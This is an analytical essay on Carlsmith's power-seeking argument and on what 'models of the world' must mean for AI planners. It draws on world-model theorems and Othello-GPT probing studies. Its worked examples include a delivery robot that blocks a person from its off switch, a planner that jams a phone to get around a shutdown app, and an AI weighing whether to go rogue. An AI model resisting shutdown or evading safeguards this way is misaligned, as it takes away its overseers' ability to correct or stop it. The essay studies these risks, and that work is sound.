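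So a 50% transition is known to within about 0.11. For a 1% transition, the possible error is about twice the probability, so the agent need not know that the event can happen at all. For example, if only 1% of the pancake robot's flips land, the chance that none of 25 lands is 0.78, and the robot should press red even when k is 0. It should do the same if landing is impossible or has a probability of 2.5%. Its choices on these goals are the same in all three cases, so we can't tell from them whether it knows the difference.

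For common events, the actual error is often smaller than the limit. If exactly half the flips land, a robot with δ = 0.1 must change buttons at k = 12 or 13, which gives an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52.

The accuracy improves with deeper goals and a lower failure rate, and greater depth can make up for a higher failure rate. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one (δ = 0.9) gives the same guarantee as our robot if it maintains that rate on goals up to depth 451. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent cannot be trained to generalise to long tasks without learning a world model.

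### Short tasks, and a test on 20 states

The theorem gives no useful information about goals of depth 1, so Richens and colleagues prove a separate result for short-sighted agents, which pursue only goals that they must achieve with their next action. The choices of even a perfect short-sighted agent put no limits on any single transition probability. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to reach each target, but not how likely that action is to succeed. A robot might always flip with its left hand because that hand is better, without knowing whether it succeeds nine times in ten or one time in ten.

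Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount. The procedure had access only to the agents' choices. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced.

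These agents did not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. However much they were trained, they failed completely at some goals, so their worst-case δ was 1 and the bound guaranteed nothing. The procedure still worked because their average failure rate was low. But Richens and colleagues had built each agent to choose its actions using an explicit learned model, so the experiment shows only that the procedure can recover a model known to be there. The only evidence here that agents built without an explicit model acquire a model is the proof.

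### A model that nothing consults

Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that an agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. The agent "contains" a model only in the sense that someone could calculate the transition function from its responses to enough goals, much as they could calculate single steps from the whole successor representation.

Suppose Block's machine has a table that lists the correct button for the pancake goal at every value of k. We can work out p from that table to within the error bound, so the table contains a model of pancake-flipping in the theorem's sense. But the table only matches a goal to a button, and no part of it predicts what a flip will do. The theorem therefore establishes the content that the action-outcome reading requires, but it can't show that an agent meets the query reading.

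### Is the world its own best model?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that intelligent behaviour does not need internal models. As Richens and colleagues summarise his view, the world is its own best model, and intelligence can emerge from repeatedly perceiving and acting. A robot that can look at a table at any moment has little reason to store a map of it, which could go out of date.

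The theorem seems to contradict this, even under conditions that should suit Brooks, where the agent sees the full state of its world at every step. By looking, the robot can tell where the pancake is now, but the either-or goal depends on how many of the next 25 will land. The robot has to commit itself with its first action, before it has seen any results. If we let it practise first, it could flip a few pancakes and count how many land, but its memory of the count would then be a small model.

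Brooks could reply that many tasks do not demand an early commitment, and the theorem's companion result supports him for short-sighted goals. He could also reply that he was arguing against explicit models that a robot builds and reasons over, and that a transition function an outsider can calculate from the robot's choices is not such a model. The second reply seems right, so he and Richens and colleagues could both be correct about the same robot. The theorem does count against the hope that model-free methods can avoid the difficulty of learning how the world works, because a general agent has to learn this in some form.

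### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) quotes the same error bound and removes two of its assumptions. One is that the agent always responds to the same goal and history with the same action. The choices of an agent that sometimes acts at random still reveal the transition probabilities if δ is below ½. At ½, the agent could meet its target by tossing a coin between red and blue every time, and its choices would then reveal nothing about those probabilities.

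The guarantee is weaker for randomised agents. With δ = 0.1 and 25 flips, the limit on the error for a transition with 50% probability would rise from about 0.11 to about 0.19 if the pancake robot chose partly at random.

Cifuentes also drops the assumption that the agent can see what state it is in. The result still holds even if every state looks the same. A blindfolded robot that moves at random will eventually flip 25 pancakes, because the goal has no deadline, though it may never find out that it has succeeded. Its only real decision is which button to press at the start, and for that it needs to know p.

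The extension to hidden states depends on stating the goals in terms of the real states of the world. If we stated them in terms of what the robot observes, and everything looked the same to it, a perfect robot would not need a model at all. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if slow success counted for less than fast success. People usually want an agent to act on what it can observe and to finish in reasonable time, so the extension is a weaker guide to real systems than it first appears.

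A further result in the same paper needs much simpler goals, each with only two alternatives, such as "flip two pancakes in a row that land, or three in a row that miss". The behaviour of an agent that does well on these goals is enough to estimate the transition probabilities, and the error shrinks faster as the goals get deeper.

### Agents that are good at some things

Richens and colleagues require one failure rate to hold for every goal up to a given depth, but real systems do better on some goals than on others. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that if an imperfect agent chooses deterministically from its goal and present state alone, then for any failure rate below 1, there is some sufficiently deep goal on which the agent does worse.

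Small faults can add up. If an agent is 99% as likely as the best possible agent to get each step right, it is about 37% as likely to complete 100 steps and less than 1% as likely to complete 500. In the formula, deeper goals can compensate for a high failure rate, but an imperfect agent of this kind can't keep the same failure rate as goals get deeper.

Lu and colleagues therefore ask what an agent must know about one transition at a time. They construct goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. If the agent passes their test on these goals, the limit on its error is much tighter. With n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.04 for a transition with a probability of 50%. For a transition with a probability of 1%, it is still slightly more than 0.01, so passing the test doesn't show that the agent models rare events accurately.

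They tried this in a maze with 625 positions, using an agent that planned with a model it had learned from random wandering. When they put a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, the agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed, the agent behaved erratically and often went in loops.

The test needs the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, to decide whether the agent passes. It therefore can't show what an agent knows about a part of the world that nobody has measured.

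When an agent does badly, we can infer much less about its model of the world from its behaviour. Lu and colleagues show that if an agent falls far enough short on a set of goals, we can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour would count as competent. Suppose a robot keeps pressing blue when k is 20, although only half its flips land. It may wrongly believe that nine in ten land, or it may have the right figure and be bad at working out the odds. The coin-tosser's problem therefore remains, but only in the areas where the agent is incompetent.

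### From past behaviour to new circumstances

These theorems let us infer an agent's knowledge from its competence, but they assume the competence. The claim that the agent does well on every goal in the set is already a prediction about goals nobody has given it. A record of successes gives good support for that prediction only if the untested goals resemble the tested ones.

Even if the agent has the knowledge, it may not apply it to other goals. Richens and colleagues say that learning a set of simple tasks can imply enough knowledge to generalise *in principle* to any task. A planner would also generalise in practice, but the table of pancake buttons would not, since it has no row for a goal such as "press green if you expect fewer than three of the next ten to land", although the answer follows from the value of p that the table contains.

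A change in the environment is harder still, because the theorem assumes that transition probabilities stay the same. Richens and colleagues compare their result with an earlier one by Richens and Everitt (2024), which showed that agents that adapt to many changes in their environment must have learned a causal model. This takes strictly more knowledge than handling new goals in a fixed environment. For example, a robot may know that when it presses a switch, a light comes on and a hob heats up, which is all it needs to know to cook. If someone removes the bulb, the robot can't tell whether the hob will still work, because it never had to learn whether the light and the heat affect each other.

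Past behaviour is much better evidence if it includes responses to surprises. The devaluation experiments with rats worked because the experimenters changed the food before the rats could learn how this affected the result of pressing the lever. Suppose a system with no usable model responds correctly to a changed situation by luck one time in ten, and a planner always responds correctly. Three successes in unrelated changed situations would then be 1,000 times more likely from the planner. A thousand successes in the usual situation might not distinguish the two at all.

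This reasoning does not apply to situations unlike any in the tests. If nobody has ever tried to switch a system off, its past behaviour gives no direct evidence of how it would respond. A prediction would need other support, such as evidence from inside the system that its choices depend on a model and that the model covers being switched off.

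## Which reading the power-seeking argument needs

Carlsmith's argument depends on predicting how AI systems would behave in untested situations, including when someone tries to switch them off. He bases these predictions on instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that capable planners with problematic objectives will seek power by default. So the argument needs a reading of "models of the world" under which that hypothesis is plausible for the systems that count as having such models.

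### Instrumental convergence

The hypothesis concerns *misaligned* behaviour, which Carlsmith defines as unintended behaviour that comes from problems with a system's objectives. A trading program that tries to make money and misjudges a share price behaves in an unintended way, but it is not misaligned. Carlsmith compares misaligned behaviour to an employee stealing from the company, and ordinary failure to an employee giving a bad presentation. Misaligned *power-seeking* is a misaligned attempt to gain or keep power.

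Suppose an APS system misbehaves on some physically possible input because it is planning, with strategic awareness, in pursuit of problematic objectives. According to the hypothesis, we should expect it to also seek power in unintended ways on some possible inputs. Carlsmith adds "in general and by default", so he allows exceptions.

His reason is that power helps with almost anything. He defines power roughly as anything that is useful to many kinds of agent with many different aims, so its usefulness is nearly a matter of definition. Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he lists five examples: staying in operation, keeping one's objectives unchanged, becoming more capable, developing technology and acquiring resources. A system with strategic awareness can work out how these would help it, and so can respond to the incentive to pursue them.

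Many people understand power well but don't seem to want much of it, which is an obvious objection to the argument. Carlsmith replies that they would usually have to give up too much to get it. Few people find it worthwhile to devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. Power-seeking therefore depends on what an agent wants and can do, as well as on what it understands.

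Other critics doubt that the incentive to seek power is strong enough. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for existential risk needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence hypothesis and that none of its leading defences establishes one. In his paper on power-seeking theorems, he raises five challenges to attempts to prove something like it mathematically, such as the models by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares and by Alexander Turner and colleagues. A stricter definition of a world model would not answer him, because better predictions help a system to see what power would do for it but don't make the benefit larger.

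### What the prediction requires of a model

Carlsmith is sympathetic to the hypothesis, but he names it as one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead. It works only if his concepts of planning and strategic awareness are robust enough to support a certain kind of prediction. We should expect a system to seek power in a given situation, by default, if:

- it would be planning in pursuit of problematic objectives in that situation,
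- seeking power there would promote those objectives, and
- the models it uses in planning put it in a position to recognise this.

Power can promote a system's objectives even if the system contains no information about this. More memory would help many chess programs play better, but they don't try to get more. For the power-seeking argument to apply, the system's model has to connect power with its objectives.

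The power-seeking argument needs a model that covers actions the system has not taken. Developers will usually correct a system that openly resists them during testing, so in most of the situations Carlsmith worries about, the system would be seeking power for the first time. A record of the results of its usual behaviour would not cover power-seeking. The successor representation has this weakness because it predicts what follows if the system keeps behaving as usual.

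The model also has to guide the system's choices, since we have no reason to expect a system to act on information it never consults.

The model should also work for different objectives, though this requirement is looser. A system with one fixed objective could manage with a model that, like MuZero's, predicts only how well the system will do on that objective. But Carlsmith's hypothesis covers systems with many problematic objectives, and developers may not know which ones a system has acquired. Many systems also get a new objective with each task, so their models have to represent what power leads to, separately from how much the current task rewards it.

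The query reading provides the first two of these features by definition, while the action-outcome reading provides only some coverage of actions, and the tracking reading provides neither. Carlsmith says he has tried to build something like the validity of his prediction into the definitions of agentic planning and strategic awareness. This could make the argument circular, because if a system that failed to seek useful power could not count as a planner, no planner could be a counterexample to instrumental convergence. Carlsmith avoids this by treating the hypothesis as an empirical claim and accepting that some strategically aware planners might not seek power.

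### A robot and its off switch

A robot delivers parcels in an office building, and its only objective is to deliver each one on time. It can set off at once, or it can first push a trolley across the corridor behind it so that nobody can reach it. On an ordinary day, its chance of success is 1.00 if it sets off at once and 0.95 if it moves the trolley first, because moving the trolley takes time.

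Today a person is standing near the robot's off switch. If the robot sets off at once, there is a 30% chance the person will switch it off, so it succeeds 70% of the time. If it first blocks the person with the trolley, it succeeds 95% of the time. Blocking the person is a small act of power-seeking, because it stops people from controlling the robot.

We can compare four versions of the robot:

- The *detector* has a camera that registers the person, and a rule that it sets off whenever someone loads a parcel.
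- The *old learner* has stored action values of 1.00 for setting off and 0.95 for blocking. It learned them when nobody was ever near the switch.
- The *retrained learner* has practised both actions with the person there, and its stored values have settled at 0.70 and 0.95.
- The *planner* has a model in which people near an off switch sometimes press it, and a robot that is off delivers nothing. It calculates 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70 for setting off and 0.95 for blocking, although it has never blocked anyone.

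| Version | Value of setting off | Value of blocking | What it does | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | None | None | Sets off | 70% |
| Old learner | 1.00 | 0.95 | Sets off | 70% |
| Retrained learner | 0.70 | 0.95 | Blocks the person | 95% |
| Planner | 0.70 | 0.95 | Blocks the person | 95% |

The detector has perfect information about the person, so under the tracking reading, it has a model. But this doesn't help us predict whether it will set off, block the person or sound a horn, because that depends entirely on the rule its designers gave it.

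The old learner could change quickly. With a learning rate of 0.2, the student's rate when she delivered leaflets, a single failed delivery would lower its value for setting off from 1.00 to 0.80, which is already below 0.95. However, it has to fail first, and someone has to switch it on again and let it learn from the failure.

The retrained learner and the planner behave the same way until the company replaces the switch with an app on the person's phone. Blocking the person then no longer prevents a shutdown, so a robot that does it succeeds only if it is on time and the person doesn't press the button, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665. The retrained learner keeps blocking people until it learns from experience to stop. The planner, if someone tells it about the app, sets off at once, because that gives it a 0.70 chance of success. If its model also covers phone signals,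 it might consider jamming the phone. If jamming takes as long as moving the trolley, the chance of success goes back up to 0.95.

This is much closer to what Carlsmith fears than the retrained learner's habit is. The company's new safeguard stops the habit, but the planner can look for a way around the safeguard.

The planner can also reuse its model for another job. Let v be the worth of finishing the job and w the worth of not finishing it. If the odds are the same as today, blocking is better than setting off by

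(0.95v + 0.05w) − (0.70v + 0.30w) = 0.25(v − w)

which is positive whenever finishing is better than not finishing. It doesn't matter whether the job is delivering parcels, collecting rubbish or photographing the carpets. This is a small case of instrumental convergence, and the planner only has to put in new values for v and w. The retrained learner has numbers for deliveries and would have to start again.

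If blocking people is itself bad by the robot's own criteria, with a cost of c, the robot blocks the person only when 0.25(v − w) is greater than c. With v at 1 and w at 0, it leaves the person alone if c is above 0.25. A good world model therefore makes the system's behaviour depend on how the costs and benefits of power compare, which doesn't guarantee power-seeking.

### How each reading affects the premises

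The table below shows how each reading affects Carlsmith's first four premises, assuming that "models" means the same thing in agentic planning and in strategic awareness. The last row adds a stricter reading, which requires a system to contain an explicit simulator of its environment and a separate procedure that searches it.

| Reading | 1. APS systems become possible | 2. Strong incentives to build them | 3. Much harder to build ones that never seek power | 4. Some seek power in very damaging ways |
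|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Easier to believe, since almost any capable system has a model | Follows from the demand for capable systems | Little support, since nothing connects power with the objectives | Little support, for the same reason |
| Action-outcome | Somewhat easier to believe | Plausible, since it is useful to know what actions lead to | Supported only if the mapping guides choice | Supported only if the mapping guides choice |
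| Query | Harder to believe | Depends on how useful planning is | Supported if the model covers power | Supported if it covers the situations the systems meet |
| Explicit simulator | Harder still | Weaker, since other designs may do the same work | Supported for these systems | Supported for these systems, but misses others |

Carlsmith's case for the second premise already assumes more than tracking. His main reason is that agentic planning is useful for tasks such as selling products or running experiments. He says getting things done often requires, or at least benefits from, using a model of how actions relate to outcomes to choose actions. A thermometer's information about the temperature would not be enough for choosing actions this way.

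He gives two further reasons, on which he puts less weight. Training planners may turn out to be the cheapest way to automate many tasks, even ones that don't require planning, and planning may develop in a sophisticated system whether its developers want it or not. He says it would be a substantial source of comfort if APS systems turned out not to be uniquely useful. That comfort is possible only if the definition leaves room for capable systems that aren't APS systems, and on the tracking reading it leaves very little room.

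He is also wary of claiming that a task requires planning just because people plan when they do it. He thinks such predictions have a poor track record. Playing StarCraft and writing code both seemed to need high-level planning, but when he wrote, it was unclear whether the systems that did them were planning at all. Someone who reads "models of the world" loosely can miss this warning, because on that reading any system that succeeds at a hard task has a model.

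### Trivialisation and equivocation

If every capable system counts as having a model of the world, having one can't explain why some capable systems are more dangerous than others. The premises of the power-seeking argument may still be true, but they need other support.

Equivocation is worse, because it can make a bad argument look good. Someone equivocates if they accept the first premise on a loose reading and the third on a strict one. Carlsmith himself warns that it seems possible to conflate weaker and stronger concepts at different points in one's reasoning.

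His own probabilities show how much it could matter. For the six premises in order, they are 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5.1%. If a reader decides that almost any capable program has a model of the world, and so raises the first probability to 95% but leaves the others alone, her total rises to about 7.5%, although she has learned nothing new about AI. If the systems she has added are harmless, the chance of catastrophe is still 5.1%. She should have lowered the combined probability of the five later premises from about 7.9% to about 5.4%, because a smaller share of APS systems would now be dangerous.

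The same mistake can make the risk look too small. A sceptic might demand an explicit simulator before accepting that APS systems are possible, then think of simple detectors when judging whether they would seek power.

### What the reviewers disagreed about

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers of Carlsmith's draft for some rough probabilities (*Alignment report reviewer questions*). In the twelve individual reviews it published, the probabilities for the first premise range from 10% to more than 99%. Much of that range reflects disagreement about how soon advanced AI will arrive, but some of it may come from the definitions. Thorstad wanted more clarity about agentic planning and about how broad strategic awareness has to be. Eli Lifland also found strategic awareness unclear, and an anonymous reviewer was hesitant about the definition of APS systems.

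Thorstad gave the first premise a probability of 75%, which is higher than Carlsmith's, but gave the third only 0.1%. His doubts about instrumental convergence are enough to explain these numbers. Someone who read the definition loosely would produce similar ones, but they don't show that Thorstad read it that way.

Ben Garfinkel, another reviewer, pressed the point hardest in a later exchange with Carlsmith, where he compared AlphaGo with and without its tree search. With the search, the program simulates the results of possible moves and uses the simulations to choose one. Without it, the network just outputs a move, and Garfinkel could see no sense in which it was planning, even if it played as well as a person. If a less demanding notion of planning covered both versions, he said, he no longer understood what the distinction was for or why it mattered.

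Garfinkel suggested that planners can improve their decisions without learning anything new. A chess player can reject the obvious move after thinking for longer, but a network that produces its answer in a single pass can't take more time. He acknowledged that a very deep network might do something like a search within one pass, but thought eight layers were far too few for much searching.

Carlsmith replied that planning requires something like simulations, and an output that depends on them in the right way, which is almost exactly the query reading. He didn't require the system's general way of acting to improve as a result, and he thought a single-pass network could meet his condition in principle. Jenner and colleagues later found look-ahead in a chess network that chooses its move in one pass. This supports him on that point, though it doesn't show how common such networks are.

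He also explained that he cared about this kind of planning because the instrumental convergence argument makes most sense if the system runs simulations that let it notice incentives to seek power and respond to them. This is probably his clearest statement of why he included the phrase "models of the world".

### A reading that excludes dangerous systems

Garfinkel's test would make the definition stricter. Carlsmith agreed that systems that pass the test are more dangerous in one respect, because they can change their behaviour without new data. But he described a system that fails the test and is still dangerous. In his example, none of a developer's existing planners seeks power. The developer then trains a new planner that can run more sophisticated simulations but can't learn while in use. On some inputs, the new planner works out that seeking power would help, and does so.

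Our delivery robot might run the same calculation from scratch every morning, with no memory of the day before, and it would still block the person.

Other strict readings have the same problem. Requiring a simulator separate from the planner would exclude the Sokoban network, whose connections extend routes and prune them at the same time. Requiring each planner to be a single component would exclude one of Carlsmith's own examples. He imagines automating a chief executive's job with several systems that don't plan individually. One predicts how a plan would affect the company's long-term earnings, and another generates plans that the predictor rates highly. A third predicts whether human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. Together they make plans by consulting predictions, and we would want the definition to cover systems that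 do this.

The definition also should not require the model to be right about everything. The robot needs only a rough estimate of how likely the person is to press the switch. Blocking reduces its deliveries by 5%, so it will block whenever it estimates the chance at more than 5%. It will block whether its estimate is 15% or 30%. If its estimate is 4%, it will set off without blocking, because setting off then has a value of 0.96, compared with 0.95 for blocking.

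### Does strategic awareness already supply the strength?

A defender of a loose reading could say that it does no harm, because APS systems also need strategic awareness, which requires models that represent the effects of gaining and keeping power. On this view, almost any system can count as an agentic planner, because the strategic awareness requirement excludes the systems that don't matter.

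This reply is partly right. Carlsmith's six premises are about systems with all three properties, so the little information a thermostat has about a room doesn't affect his conclusion. But strategic awareness helps only because he defines it in terms of the models a system *uses in making plans*. Without that condition, strategic awareness isn't enough for the argument.

For example, the delivery robot might have a route planner that uses a floor plan, and a separate language component that talks to people in the lift. If someone asks what would happen if a person pressed the off switch, the language component answers well. The robot therefore plans with a model, and it has a model that covers power. But the route planner can't use the language component's model, so the robot sets off without taking account of a person standing by the switch.

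Carlsmith's definition of strategic awareness excludes this robot, because the models that cover power must be the same ones it uses to generate plans. This does not make the loose reading harmless, because that requirement brings in the query reading, which gives the argument its strength.

Relying on strategic awareness for this is also awkward when judging simpler systems. Carlsmith says that AlphaGo is an agentic planner without strategic awareness, and that forest fires are not agentic planners. To distinguish them, we need an account of planning that doesn't mention power.

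### Does the word "plan" already imply a model?

Perhaps that account is already part of what "plan" means. Making a plan, in the ordinary sense, means choosing a course of action for its likely results, which requires predicting them. If so, the phrase "on the basis of models of the world" adds nothing to the definition.

Several restatements of the argument seem to assume this. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) gives it in four steps: some systems become capable enough to be dangerous, some of these develop misaligned goals, some of them seek power to achieve those goals, and humanity loses control as a result. This version has no separate step about planning or models. *Robustness and Resource Control* (Levinstein and Rushing, 2023) begins its "Ur-argument" with the premise that it is possible to build AI systems that are smarter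 than humans and have goals.

These versions are easier to remember, but they still require a model. A system that seeks power *in order to* achieve its goals must have something inside it that connects power to those goals. Otherwise it gains power by accident or habit, and its goals don't explain why.

People also use "plan" more loosely. A delivery company's scheduling program might sort each day's parcels by postcode and send out the vans in that order. It makes plans and the vans carry them out, but it never predicts what would happen under a different order. The clause about models makes clear that this isn't agentic planning. The clause is necessary only when "plan" is used in this loose sense, but it is worth keeping because it tells researchers what to look for inside a system.

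### Power-seeking without a model

A more serious objection is that systems can seek power without any model of what power does. The retrained learner blocks people because blocking worked in training. If trained habits are enough to produce power-seeking, the query reading seems to leave out part of the danger.

Carlsmith's example of an AI system discovering that resources are useful may be a case of this. OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them, and gave neither team a direct reward for handling objects. The hiders learned to move blocks and lock them in place to keep the seekers out of their room. The seekers then learned to use a ramp to get in, so the hiders learned to take the ramp first and lock it in the room with them. In another environment,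 the seekers learned to ride on boxes, and the hiders responded by locking every box and ramp.

The hiders had no obvious use for the ramps and took them because they were useful to their opponents. This looks like a struggle for resources, but Carlsmith says it is unclear how much planning to ascribe to these agents. He also points out that the trainers were not trying to discourage the behaviour, and that the experiment seems to have been a test of whether agents would learn to use tools. The result shows that training can produce competition over resources, but not whether the agents predicted what would happen if they left the ramps alone.

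Carlsmith's alternative argument, which leaves out planning and relies on how systems generalise, runs roughly as follows:

1. A system's behaviour promotes a certain kind of outcome in a wide range of complex circumstances.
2. We should expect this behaviour to generalise to some new circumstance.
3. In the new circumstance, seeking power would promote that kind of outcome.
4. So we should expect the system to seek power there.

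As he says, the second step needs the most argument. For example, the retrained learner's blocking behavior promoted deliveries while the switch was on its casing but was useless once the switch had moved to a phone. Someone who knew only that the robot "promotes deliveries" might have expected it to deal with the phone as well.

The step is more plausible for a system that has succeeded in a very wide range of circumstances. But the theorem by Richens and colleagues suggests that if a system is competent at enough different goals, its policy encodes a model of its environment, whether or not the system consults that model. So the systems for which Carlsmith's alternative argument works best may also be the most likely to have models.

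Carlsmith mentions another weakness. If developers trained the system to promote the outcome without any power-seeking they could observe, there is less reason to expect it to seek power in a new situation.

Systems might also come to value power for its own sake, for instance because having it went along with success in training. Carlsmith set this possibility aside in 2021, but explains in a 2025 essay, the second in the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, that it changes the structure of the argument. We could no longer rely only on power being useful for a wide range of objectives, and would need specific evidence about which motivations training produces. Such a system might still need a model of the world to pursue power effectively, just as people who love money for its own sake still have to work out how to make it.

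These possibilities are reasons to worry about other systems as well as planners, but not to loosen the definition of a planner, because a system with a dangerous habit needs a different argument and different tests. We would study the retrained learner's training to find out whether it is dangerous, but for the planner we would also need to know what its model covers and what its goal is.

### Planners that never consider power

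A planner can also have a good model without seeking power. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system that controls an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply towns A and B, but a problem with its objectives makes it supply only town A in certain storms. This behavior is misaligned and possibly very harmful, but the system isn't hacking into other computers to improve its calculations or resisting people who try to remove it.

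Carlsmith then imagines a version with strategic awareness. It plans in pursuit of its bad objective and has a model that accurately represents what having power would do, but it never considers plans that involve seeking power. He thinks ordinary training might produce systems like this, because developers will presumably select strongly against power-seeking they can see, and perhaps against thinking about it too.

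This controller satisfies the query reading, since it consults its model about plans for the grid. Its model would also give correct predictions about the benefits of power if the planning process queried it about them. The controller therefore seems to meet the condition that its models put it "in a position to recognise" those benefits, yet it doesn't seek power. The prediction of power-seeking therefore has to be a default with exceptions. Carlsmith doubts that such a system would be easy to produce, because its planning would have to keep skipping over options that its own model predicts would help.

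We can give the delivery robot the same limitation by leaving "use the trolley" off the list of actions it considers. It then sets off and succeeds 70% of the time. Further training that rewards successful deliveries with people near the switch will favour versions that add the trolley to the list, since they succeed 95% of the time. Training that penalises blocking would favour versions that leave it off. So whether the limitation lasts depends on how the developers train the robot and whether they can see what it does with the trolley.

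### The 2025 agency prerequisites

In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith separates several things that his 2021 definition had run together. He uses "going rogue" for seeking power in problematic and unintended ways, and he lists four conditions on an AI system's agency for the central cases of it:

- *Agentic planning*: it can search over plans for achieving outcomes, choose between them by some criteria, and carry them out.
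- *Planning-driven behaviour*: a process of that kind drives what it does in the case at hand.
- *Adequate execution coherence*: it is consistent enough to carry out the plan it chooses, without abandoning it for other priorities.
- *Consideration of rogue options*: its search includes at least one plan that involves going rogue.

His statement of agentic planning no longer mentions models of the world. They appear instead in the fourth condition, which requires models sophisticated enough for the system to recognise paths to power and the benefits of having it. The essay's summary of all four conditions also refers to planning that uses such models. So he now specifies the model mainly by what it must enable the system to recognise, which is close to what instrumental convergence requires.

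The biggest change is that being able to plan and having behaviour driven by planning are now separate conditions. Carlsmith again uses the example of a language model that writes a business plan on request, and he adds that planning doesn't always drive people's behaviour either. The habitual rat and the absent-minded walker both have world models on the action-outcome reading, but they fail the second condition.

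The fourth condition deals with the grid controller. Carlsmith distinguishes two cases in which a system doesn't consider going rogue. In the first, the system would have rejected the plan anyway, like an employee who has never thought of embezzling and would be horrified by the idea. In the second, the system would have chosen the plan if it had thought of it, like a sociopath who never thinks of robbing an elderly neighbour although it would suit him very well. Carlsmith finds it more worrying to rely on the second kind of system not considering it, because our safety would then depend on a very capable system continuing to make a mistake by its own standards.

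To go rogue, a system that meets all four conditions also has to care about outcomes over a long enough period to gain power and use it. Someone who has to finish a coding task in ten minutes may have no time to hack into extra computers, however useful they would be. Going rogue also has to be the better choice overall. Carlsmith thinks he and others had left instrumental convergence "too amorphous" on this point, since a system can have some incentive to seek power without having enough to go rogue.

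He compares a system's best rogue option with its best alternative, using the example of an employee who could steal $10 million from her company. Her choice depends on how happy she is in her job, how much she wants the money, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, and how badly she wants to avoid being caught. If she thinks she has only a 50% chance of getting away with it, the risk of being caught may be enough to stop her.

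Suppose there is a 20% chance that the trolley jams and the person notices, after which the company scraps the robot. If the robot counts being scrapped as a loss of 2 and otherwise does as well as before, blocking is worth 0.8 × 0.95 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.36. Setting off at once is still worth 0.70, so the robot leaves the trolley alone.

These calculations matter much less if power is easy to get. When a system can take over by many routes and is almost certain to succeed, it has little reason to fear failure and can probably find a route that doesn't conflict with its scruples. Carlsmith says the argument then needs only a very weak form of instrumental convergence, because a small benefit from power is enough to make seeking it worthwhile. Without such an advantage, the system has to weigh its options in detail, and its choice will depend on how accurately its model represents the chance and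 consequences of failure. If the robot's model left out the jammed trolley, the robot would block the person without knowing the risk.

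## Language-model agents under each reading

In 2021, when Carlsmith left open whether GPT-3 met the definition, GPT-3 only continued text. Developers now turn similar models into agents by running them in a loop. A program gives the language model a task and some tools, carries out the command the model writes, adds the result to the text, and prompts the model for another command. Many of these models also write out their reasoning before each command. These agents carry out plans as well as write them, but this doesn't show that a model of the world guides their choice of commands.

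Some agents are easy to classify. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) describes an agent in which one model proposes several actions, a second predicts what each would return, and a third scores the predictions. The agent takes the action with the best score. It meets the query reading for the same reason that MuZero does. An agent that has only a single network and the text it writes is harder to classify.

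### A board the network never sees

The best-known evidence that such a network can track a world comes from *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), which trained a much smaller network of the same type as GPT-3 on transcripts of the board game Othello. Each transcript listed the squares the players chose, and the network's only task was to continue the list with a legal move. It never saw a board or the rules. In Othello, a player must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours of discs that may have changed several times.

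After the network had trained on 20 million random games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorization can't explain this. Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it, and that copy's error rate on games outside its training data was still only 0.02%.

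The researchers then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the network's activations. Linear probes had error rates above 20% at every layer, not much better than the 27% to 29% they had on an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer of computation got the error rate down to 1.7%, but never below 25% on the untrained network. The researchers then altered the activations until the probe's output showed a board with one disc changed, and the network's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the altered board.

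The linear probes failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network instead records whether each disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, and that a linear probe can read this accurately.

The choice of labels affects whether a linear probe can find a disc's colour. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when m × t = 1 and white when m × t = −1. A linear probe given m and t could find the colour only if some sum am + bt + c were positive for black discs and negative for white ones.

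- The two cases with a black disc require a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0. Adding them gives c > 0.
- The two cases with a white disc require a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0. Adding them gives c < 0.

No value of c satisfies both, so a linear probe can fail to find the colours even though the network has all the information needed to work them out. This matters for the definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, which counts only what a simple function can read.

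*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) recounts that a linear change to the activations is also enough to alter the network's predicted moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe works even on a single-layer network, so this kind of tracking doesn't need a deep network.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the network Othello-GPT as strong evidence that a language model can keep an up-to-date internal model of a changing situation. That seems right, but the network learned from random games and was not rewarded for winning. The experiments on it show that it represents the current position. They don't test whether it predicts the position that would follow a move it doesn't choose.

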